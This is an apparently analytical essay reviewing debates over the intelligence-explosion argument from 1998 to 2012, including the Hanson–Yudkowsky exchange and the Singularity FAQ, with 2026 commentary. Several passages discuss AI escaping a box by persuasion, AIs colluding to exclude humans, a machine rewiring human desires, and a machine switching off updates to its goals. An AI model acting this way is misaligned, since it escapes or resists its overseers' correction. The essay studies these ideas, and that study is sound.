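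No other item on the list has held up as well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers can explain only part of what happens inside them. Companies have invested too much in neural networks to switch to another approach.

The objection looks stronger as a claim that it was too early for useful technical research. Work on Friendly AI in the 2000s assumed that programmers would write down a system's goals, so little of it applies directly to systems that acquire their behaviour through training. In 2022 Sotala added a notice calling his article "pretty outdated", because nobody even used the term "Friendly AI" any more. Starting early seems to have helped the field more by attracting people and attention than by producing methods.

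A commenter on the blog post *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) did better than either list by asking sceptics which developments would justify serious work on safety. The suggestions included machine translation better than nine in ten human translators, computer vision that beats humans at recognising objects, and AI that solves major open problems in mathematics with proofs people can follow. One sceptic agreed that these would be "pretty interesting developments". The sceptic also thought that public discussion of nuclear weapons should have begun in about 1939, when physicists already knew that a fission weapon was possible, and that nobody had shown the same for AI.

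By 2026 AI had reached the mathematical milestone. Anyone who had waited for it before thinking about safety would have started when very capable systems were already in general use.

### "Development will be gradual"

Sotala answered that a machine of roughly human ability could become far more intelligent in a very short time. It could run on more hardware, copy itself, or improve its own software. He borrowed a scenario in which AIs do the research and double their own speed with each model. Model 1 takes two years to develop Model 2, which takes one year to develop Model 3, which takes six months to develop Model 4. The total is

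2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so an unlimited number of models would arrive within four years.

This assumes that every model is equally hard to design. If each model instead takes *d* times as much thought as the one before, each step takes *d*/2 times as long as the previous step, rather than half as long, and the total becomes 4/(2 − *d*) years. If *d* is 1.5, the total is eight years. If *d* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, every model takes two years, and there is no explosion. Sotala gave no reason to think that *d* is below 2.

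Sotala's example of self-improving software was Lenat's program Eurisko, which learned the rules of the science fiction wargame Traveller and designed a fleet that won a tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again because it had learned general lessons. Sotala wrote that the fleet won "single-handedly", but also that Eurisko had revised its rules of thumb with its creator's help, so the example is better evidence that a person and a program can improve the program together than that a program can improve itself.

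Yudkowsky did not think the case depended on extreme speed. In December 2008, he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He measured time in computing steps. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window.

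AI progress up to 2026 was gradual in the sense the objector meant. Companies released one somewhat better system after another, and the public could watch. Developers also found methods for dealing with these systems, including training on human feedback and monitoring, but the methods work imperfectly. This doesn't refute Sotala, because he was writing about what happens after machines reach human level, and AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors. But he replied only to the claim that progress would be gradual. The objector had also claimed that solutions would appear in time, which might be false even if progress stayed slow.

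### "Pure advisors"

Sotala's reply to the idea of an AI that only gives advice was mainly about competition. If two companies or countries each had such an AI, the one that let it act without waiting for a human decision would react faster. The temptation to remove the human would be "immense", and eventually somebody would do it.

This prediction was right. The chatbots that became popular in the early 2020s mostly answered questions. Within a few years their makers were selling agents that browse the web, send messages, and write and run software, largely because work goes faster when a person doesn't have to approve every step. Sotala also expected people to want independent AIs because these could serve humanity in a "neutral and bias-free" way, but that has not been much of a selling point.

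However, Sotala had shown only that people would not stick to advisors, not that an advisor would be dangerous. He mentioned the danger in a parenthesis about the risk of letting the advisor collect all the information on which humans decide. If competition is the problem, somebody could reasonably propose a law or treaty to restrain it, but Sotala had no entry for that proposal. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised an idea similar to the advisor, "tool AI", in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute's side conceded in a reply that it had not yet addressed the point in clear writing.

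### Carrico's criticism and the Rapture

The three classes missing from Sotala's list were the subject of a long public quarrel in the same months. Dale Carrico taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008), thought Carrico knew transhumanism better than any other opponent he was aware of.

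Carrico objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology, though not to predictions of big changes, which he thought likely himself. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), he described three habits that support one another: dwelling on an idealised far future instead of the problems now emerging, giving technology a significance people once found in religion, and identifying personally with one future instead of debating it. A commenter made the point more simply, using the example of enthusiasts who had proposed to solve water shortages by using nanotechnology to cover deserts with solar panels and desalinate the sea. The commenter wrote that access to water is largely a political and economic problem, and that paving a desert has consequences of its own.

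In *A Superlative Schema*, posted on 26 October 2007, Carrico matched the promises of futurists with the attributes of God, pairing superintelligence with omniscience, greatly extended powers and lifespans with omnipotence, and superabundance with perfect benevolence. The next day, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded, reprinted the piece as *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, so people close to the movement could easily have read it.

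McCabe answered the comparison with religion by writing that the singularity, unlike any Rapture, would be a technological event, which "ordinary humans following the ordinary laws of physics" would have to bring about themselves. This answers someone who thinks the singularity requires a miracle, but Carrico's complaint was that people who reject religion were using technology to satisfy the same wishes, and a believer in physics can do that. Nick Tarleton, a defender of the singularity who debated Carrico in *Still More on Superlativity*, had replied four months before McCabe. He agreed that ideas that sound religious are usually wrong, but added that reality "is under no obligation" to follow that rule. Tarleton's reply is better because the psychology of believers can't show whether a machine is possible.

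Carrico's political argument needed a different reply. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007) and the posts around it, he argued with Michael Anissimov, a blogger who supported the Singularity Institute. Carrico said that software already threatened people through malware, automated weapons and surveillance, and that talk of a "Robot God" would divert money from these more urgent problems. He also asked who would control a superintelligence. If a small group seemed close to building one, he expected the authorities to shut the laboratory and jail the staff. He thought only corporations and the military would otherwise have the resources to build it. He concluded that anyone sincerely worried should campaign against secret military budgets and for strict international conventions on automated weapons.

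Neither Sotala nor McCabe's post answered the question of control, which was a good one. The claim about budgets was weak in 2007. Three years earlier the Singularity Institute had struggled to fund one salary, and Carrico himself called the movement marginal. He argued that its ideas mattered more than its size because they were a concentrated form of what business and political leaders already believed about technology, but he gave little evidence of this. In *Superlative Church* (2007) he cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument that programmers' faith in future AI had led them to build word processors that wrongly "correct" people's writing. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who expected real AI fairly soon, replied that he hated those features and always switched them off. The distraction objection became harder to dismiss in the 2020s, when critics could direct it at rich companies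 and governments.

Tarleton's main answer was that priorities depend on probabilities. He argued that almost nobody was working on superintelligence, and that more people should be if there was a real chance of it within a few decades. He also said that whether a small group could build one was largely a technical question, and accused Carrico of dodging it. Another commenter asked Carrico for a criticism "about the world itself", rather than about people who hold certain beliefs. Carrico refused to argue on those terms. He said he did not entirely discount the 5 per cent risk that Singularitarians cited, but he thought they had made the number up.

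Both sides had a point. Carrico could not show that the danger deserved no attention without some view of how likely it was, and the feasibility of AI did not prove that his opponents' warnings were harmless. He also made himself easy to ignore by calling his opponents a "Robot Cult" and defending ridicule as the right response to the ridiculous.

A commenter on *A Superlative Schema* made the charge about the people involved by describing three stages in Yudkowsky's thinking: AI as the next step in evolution, then as humanity's rescuer, and finally as the main threat to humanity. The commenter compared this to a guru who turns to prophecies of doom when his following stops growing. An anonymous reader who knew the same history, and had disliked Yudkowsky's early writing, thought he had improved. People can change their minds for either reason, so the sequence doesn't show which account is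 right.

People who did not care for Carrico's vocabulary also made some of his points. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI was possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts thought, and that it did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. On the other side, Cannon (2009) accepted in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* that superlative talk was nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

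### Feasibility and desirability

In *Criticisms of the Singularity*, part of a magazine series that apparently ran from November 2009, Anissimov and Mijic later divided the objections into "feasibility critiques" and "desirability critiques". Anissimov was by then the Singularity Institute's media director.

Anissimov wrote that the most common feasibility critiques were the "Imago Dei" objection, that God made humans in his image and nobody can build anything better, and the "Microsoft Windows" objection, that people who can't write a decent operating system will not produce superintelligence. He answered the religious objection by pointing to the many known failings of human reasoning. He replied to the Windows objection that operating systems suffer from having too many programmers and no agreed theory, and that AI could reach human level if it one day had such a theory. Engineers have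 since built very capable AI without one, so the Windows objection was mistaken for a different reason than the one he gave.

He was "very sympathetic" to many of the desirability critiques, particularly the fear that a more intelligent species would replace humans. He thought superintelligence would be hard to avoid in the end, so people should study it and try to build empathy into it from the start.

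The two headings cover most of what Sotala and McCabe had listed. Neither covers the claim that talk of superintelligence does harm now, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Anissimov almost certainly knew of that claim, since he had been arguing about it with Carrico since 2007. Carrico was still answering him in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009).

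## Debates between named opponents, 1998 to 2012

Between 1998 and 2012, several advocates of the superintelligence argument debated real opponents, and Robin Hanson took part in most of the exchanges. Yudkowsky's script for the FAQ entry "But . . ." had ended where he wanted because he invented the objector. A real opponent can reject a reply, correct a bad paraphrase or raise a point the author never considered.

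### Vinge and his critics

Vernor Vinge had argued since the 1980s that people would soon create superhuman intelligence, and that nobody could foresee what would follow this "Singularity". Hanson thought conversations about the idea ranged too widely to test it, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list.

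In his replies to the critics, Vinge wrote that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. These critics more often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. An FAQ based on his earlier conversations would have answered a different objection. Hanson called the unknowability claim a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking about the future. Vinge kept his intuition, but said he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible over the previous five or ten years.

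Hardly anyone in the group doubted that human-level AI would arrive, so Vinge argued the skeptical side himself. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it never had. Perhaps the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of power adds the same fixed amount and a millionfold increase adds only about twenty times that amount. Vinge said he would bet against the Singularity if engineers went on writing predictable software, and for it if they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods for their largest systems, a description that fits neural networks fairly well.

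Vinge expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the list, Hanson complained that Vinge had given no analysis to support such a radical claim. In *Re: Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he asked Vinge to defend it himself. Yudkowsky (1998) replied under the same heading that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's. Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Yudkowsky's own assumptions.

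In 2002, Yudkowsky made small bets with people who were sure they could keep an AI confined. He played the AI and tried to persuade them to let him out, offering a demonstration instead of an argument.

### The 2008 exchange

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about fifty posts on Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. The exchange makes up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky took turns, often replying within a day, and continued in the comments. They had no moderator and no agreed motion, so each decided which points to take up.

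Hanson and Yudkowsky spent a lot of time correcting misunderstandings. Someone writing a list of objections has no opponent to make such corrections. Yudkowsky was slow to set out his argument, so Hanson wrote a summary of it and asked whether it was close enough to criticise. Yudkowsky replied with a rather different argument. When Hanson used "friendliness" to mean that no competitor dominates the others, Yudkowsky pointed out that a dominant AI could still be benevolent, and Hanson reworded his post.

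Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools that help make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in much this way. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

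Hanson drew a similar lesson from economic history. The growth rate of human capacities had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Early farmers took only about half the gains, because their neighbours copied them and interbred with them. The first industrial regions needed the rest of the world to trade with. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage of going first mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. He expected another jump, perhaps within a century, after which the world economy might double every week to month instead of every fifteen years or so, but he did not expect one project to capture most of the gains. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

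Yudkowsky thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He described intelligence as the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities, as engineers do when they arrange metal into a working car. Natural selection can also do this, but very slowly. It produced human brains, which did not redesign natural selection, and scientists have improved science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. In both cases the products improved while the process that made them stayed nearly fixed. An AI able to rewrite its own code would also improve the process. Yudkowsky saw no parallel with Engelbart's tools, because they had left his team's brains unchanged. He thought the most useful comparisons were the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence.

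He put part of this into an equation. Let *s* be the speed of computers. As long as human engineers design them, speed grows in proportion to itself, d*s*/d*t* = *s*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers, they also think *s* times as fast, so

d*s*/d*t* = *s* × *s* = *s*², which gives *s* = 1/(*C* − *t*),

and speed becomes infinite at time *C*. Yudkowsky, who wrote the equation in logarithms, did not expect a real infinity. He expected a surge that would last as long as human engineers could have kept up exponential growth.

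Hanson replied that anyone can model infinite growth by choosing two factors that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In practice, he said, dozens of factors interact and growth is usually exponential. As with Sotala's series of ever-faster models, there is no explosion if each advance is sufficiently harder than the last.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against diminishing returns from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection did not need ten times as long for each further step towards human intelligence. Hanson later answered that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate one another's discoveries, which required no great advance in brain design. On that account, human history is another example of the sharing that Hanson thought would keep any one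 AI project from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons, and that human reasoning has many visible flaws. Hanson replied by comparing himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that there was room for improvement, but said this did not show that improvements were easy to find. He later added that every AI team would have the same fast hardware. The hardware point is a good reply to the claim that one project will leave the others behind, but it gives no reason to think that AI as a whole will advance slowly.

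### Where each man put the crux

By the second week of December both men were tired, and each tried to identify their central disagreement. Hanson said the "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether a single project could grow from almost nothing until it was stronger than the rest of the world. He thought the answer depended on how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture, or general design, and how much from its content, the particular things it knows and can do. If content matters most, he argued, developers who share it will outgrow any project that works alone.

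Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's ability would multiply that ability by about a million (2²⁰). He considered this nowhere near enough to take over the world, which he guessed would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that this growth would not all happen in one week. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further gains after that.

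Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's models were full of "opaque agents", minds much like ours but cheaper and more numerous. He said Hanson never looked inside these minds to consider making them larger or better designed. Hanson answered that all useful models leave things out, and that thousands of specialists had tested his concepts over decades, while Yudkowsky had devised his own. Yudkowsky replied that the specialists had tested Hanson's concepts only on human beings. Both men's complaints were fair, but they don't show who was right about AI.

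Hanson and Yudkowsky's estimates were closer than one might expect from the length of their debate. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 per cent. He agreed that even a chance under 1 per cent justified having some people work on the problem.

### What they agreed on

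Early in the exchange, Hanson listed seven points on which the two seemed to agree. They included that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. This agreement removed the objections Vinge had heard most often before 1998. The two also said little about present harms.

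Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on so much that their remaining disagreement, about growth, looked like the central question in the case for worry. In 2011 Yudkowsky called Hanson the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion by "around an order of magnitude". Hanson studied economic growth, so he attacked the part of the argument about growth. Dale Carrico would have asked who would own the machines, and an AI researcher might have asked whether anyone knew how to build one.

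The label "takeoff speed" is also a little misleading, because Hanson too was predicting rapid change. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year (2¹²). He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly over how widely the gains would spread.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if Hanson was right and no AI got far ahead of the others, the AIs together could leave humans behind and agree to cut them out of the legal system. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not put those institutions at risk by attacking humans. Colonial history gives reason to doubt this answer, since colonial governments often protected settlers' property while taking land from the people already there. The two wrote far less about this question than about how fast and how local AI growth would be.

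Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed that engineers would either write AI by hand or copy human brains into software. Hanson thought copying was more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky thought writing by hand was. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he used neural networks, he answered "emphatically not". Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Both were ready to challenge almost anything the other said, but they had little reason to challenge a belief they shared.

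Hanson raised one political objection that the lists of 2007 and 2008 had left out. He wrote that most people would see a plan to build a world-dominating AI as an act of war if they thought it could succeed, however benevolent the builders said the AI would be. Yudkowsky answered in *What I Think, If Not Why* with his 2004 proposal that an AI should follow humanity's considered wishes. Hanson commented that this was still the programmers' choice, and that many people would not be grateful for it. Yudkowsky compared the programmers to someone who could take a whole pie but volunteers to share it equally. This comparison defends the fairness of the outcome, but it leaves out that nobody else has agreed to let the programmers decide.

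The same post allowed for a two-year takeoff. In a comment, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that organisations had previously kept secrets for two years. That is true, but his argument now depended on secrecy as well as speed, and he had not mentioned secrecy in the post.

### The Jane Street debate and Sotala's summary

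In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people took a side in the second vote, and Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided.

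Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind. He argued that the design of the human brain must be fairly simple, because the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of data and most of that does nothing. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is badly laid out but powerful because of everything in it, and argued that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents. The size of the genome limits how complicated a newborn brain can be but not how much an adult needs to have learned, so it does not settle the disagreement.

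In a post after the debate, Hanson observed that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". This was a better guide to the following decade than Yudkowsky's estimate of ten insights. Researchers had important new ideas, but much of the progress came from training neural networks, an old method, with far more data and computing power.

Kaj Sotala's 2013 summary, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, rearranged the posts by topic, which made it easier to see which arguments had received an answer. Sotala also added some analysis. His most useful addition was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a task. If a fraction *f* of a group's work depends on one ability, and that ability becomes *n* times as fast, the whole work becomes

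1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

times as fast. Suppose an AI does 90 per cent of a project's work and becomes a thousand times faster. The project speeds up less than tenfold, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old pace. This gives some precision to an idea that both men had argued about in general terms, that a project can run away from the world only if it no longer depends on outsiders.

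### Chalmers and the academic replies

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the case a more formal structure in *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argued from three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, AI above human level will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, AI far above human level will follow soon after.

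Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so a reader could accept the whole argument while rejecting everything Yudkowsky had said about a timescale of weeks.

Separating premises from defeaters sorts objections better than a numbered list does. Someone who expects governments to ban advanced AI is predicting a defeater and may agree with all three premises, while someone who expects diminishing returns is disputing the premises. Chalmers relied on the idea that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Hanson had disputed a similar idea in 2008, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised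 it since. But defeaters make the conclusion hard to test, because if superintelligence never arrived, a defender could usually blame a war or a law.

The journal published more than twenty commentaries in 2012, followed by a reply from Chalmers. Much of the discussion was about consciousness and whether a person could survive being copied into a computer, topics the paper had also covered. Some contributors raised objections about superintelligence that were not on Sotala's or McCabe's list.

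Hanson argued in his commentary, *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict*, that a struggle between humans and more capable machines would resemble the ordinary conflict between generations, in which older people have always lost power to younger ones with different values. The objection lists of 2007 and 2008 were written on the assumption that losing control to minds with other values would be a disaster, so they had no answer for someone who regarded it as normal. One possible answer is that children inherit most of human nature, and a machine might inherit none of it.

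The computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished faster thinking from greater intelligence. If a society of machine minds ran a thousand times faster along with its whole virtual world, its members would notice no explosion, because their clocks would speed up too. Outsiders would see a thousand years of change in a single year. Yudkowsky tended to measure time in computing steps, and from this he had concluded in 2008 that a takeoff would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. Hutter's distinction exposes a weakness in that measure, because an AI that needs laboratory results or new chips has to wait for the outside world to produce them, however quickly it thinks.

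*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues, printed short replies directly after many of its chapters. In one chapter, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that the recent history of AI and neuroscience suggested progress was slowing as researchers tried to build human-like systems. This was a stronger claim than the one Sotala had answered in 2007, that development would be gradual. Yudkowsky wrote the reply. Over the next decade, neural networks improved quickly at recognising images, translating and writing, which counted against Plebe and Perconti's prediction.

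The volume printed claims alongside criticisms, but usually without further replies. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been able to respond to each other's replies for a month, which is how the need for secrecy became apparent.

### The takeoff dispute in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. So the feedback that I. J. Good described in 1965 has begun, although people still direct much of the work. The dispute is now about how strong the feedback will become.

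Amdahl's law helps to explain why so much automation has not yet caused an explosion. If writing code used to take 60 per cent of a laboratory's effort and now took no time at all, research would go only two and a half times as fast. People would still have to choose experiments and judge the results, and the experiments would still need scarce chips. But the same law suggests that gradual progress should not be much comfort, because most of the acceleration would come near the end. Fully automating 90 per cent of the work allows a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99 per cent allows a hundredfold one.

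Hanson has been closer to the truth about locality so far. Several large companies have models of similar ability, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Nothing like the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described at Jane Street has appeared. Hanson also said that AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's systems did so by training on human writing. But he expected copies of human brains to come first, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky was right that a system that could learn would matter more than one that engineers had filled with facts.

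A small lead could matter more as research speeds up. A company three months ahead of its rivals, working ten times as fast as companies do today, would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how large the leads are.

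## The 2011 Singularity FAQ and its critics

Hanson could criticise Yudkowsky's argument about growth because Yudkowsky spent weeks writing it out for him. Others complained that they could not find the Singularity Institute's case stated clearly anywhere. One was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose work the Institute had once helped to fund. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) used "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design will very likely wipe out humanity. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for it.

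Goertzel therefore put the argument together himself. In his version, such an AI would probably improve itself very fast. The vast majority of possible minds have goals that do not fit human values well enough to keep people around, and the AI would then probably be one of them. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises but did not accept the premises.

Alexander Kruel, one of the Institute's most persistent critics on LessWrong, followed within days. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), he asked the Institute to set out its reasoning mathematically, including its probabilities and how it had reached them. He suggested using two economists' explanation of why deflecting asteroids matters as a model. He also listed nine uncertainties for the Institute to address, including what harm slowing AI research might do, whether a superintelligence would be dangerous without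 advanced nanotechnology, and why the great majority of AI scientists disagreed.

In one of the nine, Kruel suggested that if AIs often escaped their makers and turned everything within reach into paperclips, astronomers might expect to see the results, and they have seen none. This argument is weaker than it looks, because astronomers also see no sign of friendly AIs or of any other expanding civilisation, so there may be nobody out there to build AIs.

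A commenter replied that no defensible numbers existed, that the Institute had only rough intuitions, and that publishing them would give people who had already made up their minds "something to attack". Kruel answered that he wanted a formula with blanks for readers' own estimates, and did not need numbers fit for peer review. His request was reasonable, and fear of attack was a poor reason to refuse it, since a critic who attacks a particular number at least shows where the disagreement is.

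Goertzel predicted in the same discussion that a formal version would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because each premise was so uncertain. His own reconstruction, for example, contains two steps marked "probably". If a reader thinks each could have a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the chance that both hold could be anywhere from 1 to 81 per cent.

Another commenter thought that even a tiny chance of killing everyone made it wrong to start the AI, because a 0.1 per cent risk was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Somebody pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be wrong not to start the AI if doing so also had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving everyone. The best reply was that neither calculation is enough to decide the question if a few more years of work could improve the odds.

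### What the FAQ covered

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director later that year, wrote a new FAQ for its website called the "Singularity FAQ". MIRI later published it as the "Intelligence Explosion FAQ", a better title because people used "singularity" for several different events. When Muehlhauser announced it in *Singularity FAQ*, a reader noticed that his list of predicted dates mixed these events together. The event Ray Kurzweil expected in 2045 had little in common with the one Yudkowsky expected by 2060.

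The FAQ has four parts, which define an intelligence explosion, discuss how likely it is, describe its consequences and explain Friendly AI. Thirteen of the twenty-two questions ask for information, such as "What is whole brain emulation?" The other nine are objections, or invite one:

- Feasibility and timing: when will an intelligence explosion happen, and might it never occur?
- Motive or means to do harm: why would great intelligence produce great power, and what would a superintelligent machine want?
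- Whether safety is easy: can people keep the machine in a box, program it not to harm anyone, tell it to maximise pleasure or satisfy desires, teach it morality with machine learning, or add friendliness to any design?

None of the FAQ's questions concerns speed, politics, present harms or the people making the argument. Sotala's list had included an entry for people who expected gradual progress. Muehlhauser made speed part of the definition of an intelligence explosion, so his FAQ has no entry for someone who accepts that machines will surpass people but doubts it will happen quickly.

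The FAQ on the Institute's website left out political and other objections that the Institute's readers were raising by 2011. In *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong what a longer FAQ should cover. A commenter who had compiled an earlier FAQ with Thomas McCabe, evidently Sotala, pasted in nearly forty questions that he remembered people asking. Some were about politics, such as whether the American government would step in, whether power-hungry organisations would race to build AI first, and whether a Friendly AI would help only the rich. Another asked whether the Institute was just another "doomsday cult". The commenter added that he had never been happy with the answers and did not generally endorse them.

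Other readers wanted to know why so few AI researchers were worried. One asked why somebody who knew much less about AI should believe an argument that had failed to convince the experts. That question was harder than most in the published FAQ. Answering it well would have meant separating the experts who had examined the argument from those who had never heard of it.

Muehlhauser's FAQ partly answered Goertzel's complaint, because it stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a paragraph. It did less to answer Kruel, because it listed other people's forecasts but gave no probability for the Institute's own conclusion. In one of those forecasts, the physicist Michael Nielsen put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2100 at between 0.2 and about 70 per cent, the kind of range Goertzel had predicted.

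### The missing category

Muehlhauser's answer to "Might an intelligence explosion never occur?" covered the objections of Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and Block in two short paragraphs that drew on Chalmers's 2010 paper. In response to Searle's and Block's doubts about whether machines can have minds, he added the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a machine can really think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. He then turned to people who expect no explosion for centuries, who he wrote "don't have a specific objection" but think that hidden obstacles will turn up. He ended by noting that nuclear war, asteroids or a stable world dictatorship might prevent an explosion.

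That leaves out Hanson, who had published several specific objections, and anyone who thinks each improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. In 2012 a LessWrong commenter complained that the FAQ had no category of objections in which he would expect to find his own, though he accepted that the Institute might have considered them elsewhere.

Another commenter replied that perfecting the FAQ might not be worth the effort. He argued that people who dislike a conclusion look for the first unanswered criticism and consider the matter settled. If the Institute answered the most common objections, he said, newcomers would read the answers and think of new objections, which would then become the most common, and so on. He invited the critic to compile a library of objections himself, and suggested that "mere propaganda" might win more supporters for the same money.

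The prediction about new objections is plausible, but it is not a reason to stop. New objections are a nuisance if the objector only wants an excuse, but if the earlier answers were good, the objections that remain should be the ones most worth hearing. The reply also did not address the complaint, which was about a gap in the classification, not the length of the list. Another sentence on diminishing returns would have helped.

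### "Can't we just…?"

Muehlhauser gave his longest answers to questions that proposed a simple plan for making superintelligence safe. Two of the questions begin "Can't we just", and three more make similar suggestions.

The Singularity FAQ gave three reasons why people could not keep a superintelligence in a box for long. Its owners would want to let it out, because it could achieve their goals better with internet access. It would be more persuasive than any human. And other teams would build their own superintelligences within "weeks or decades", so somebody's box would eventually fail. The first two are good reasons. The third counts equally against Friendly AI, because another team could build an unfriendly one. It favours Friendly AI over boxing only if a Friendly AI would stop the other teams, and the FAQ does not address who would have authorised it to do so.

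He tried out definitions of harm that could be used to program a machine not to cause it. If harm means pain, the machine could rewire people so that they feel none. If it means thwarting people's desires, the machine could rewire the desires. He compared listing forbidden actions to writing a cake recipe that says not to use avocados, not to use a toaster, and so on for ever.

A reader of *Singularity FAQ* objected that people also desire not to have their desires rewired. A commenter replied by going through three ways of building a machine that satisfies human desires:

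1. The machine scores a possible future by the desires of the people living in it. It then gains by changing people into creatures who are easy to please.
2. The machine records everyone's desires on the day it starts and uses those for ever. Then nobody's later change of mind counts.
3. The machine keeps reading people's current desires and updating its goals. Call its goals today U₁ and its goals after the next update U₂. If it allows the update, it will later steer the world towards whatever is best by U₂, which is probably not best by U₁. Today it judges by U₁, so it switches the updating off and becomes the second machine.

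The third case is the most interesting because updating the machine's instructions seems like the obvious fix. The argument that a machine would resist updates holds if it plans far ahead and maximises a fixed quantity at each moment, but it does not show that every machine that takes new instructions would resist them. The reader's objection prompted a better answer than the one in the FAQ.

Readers also improved the FAQ in smaller ways. Muehlhauser first wrote that an AI designed to minimise suffering "would simply kill all humans", but changed "would" to "might" after two readers objected.

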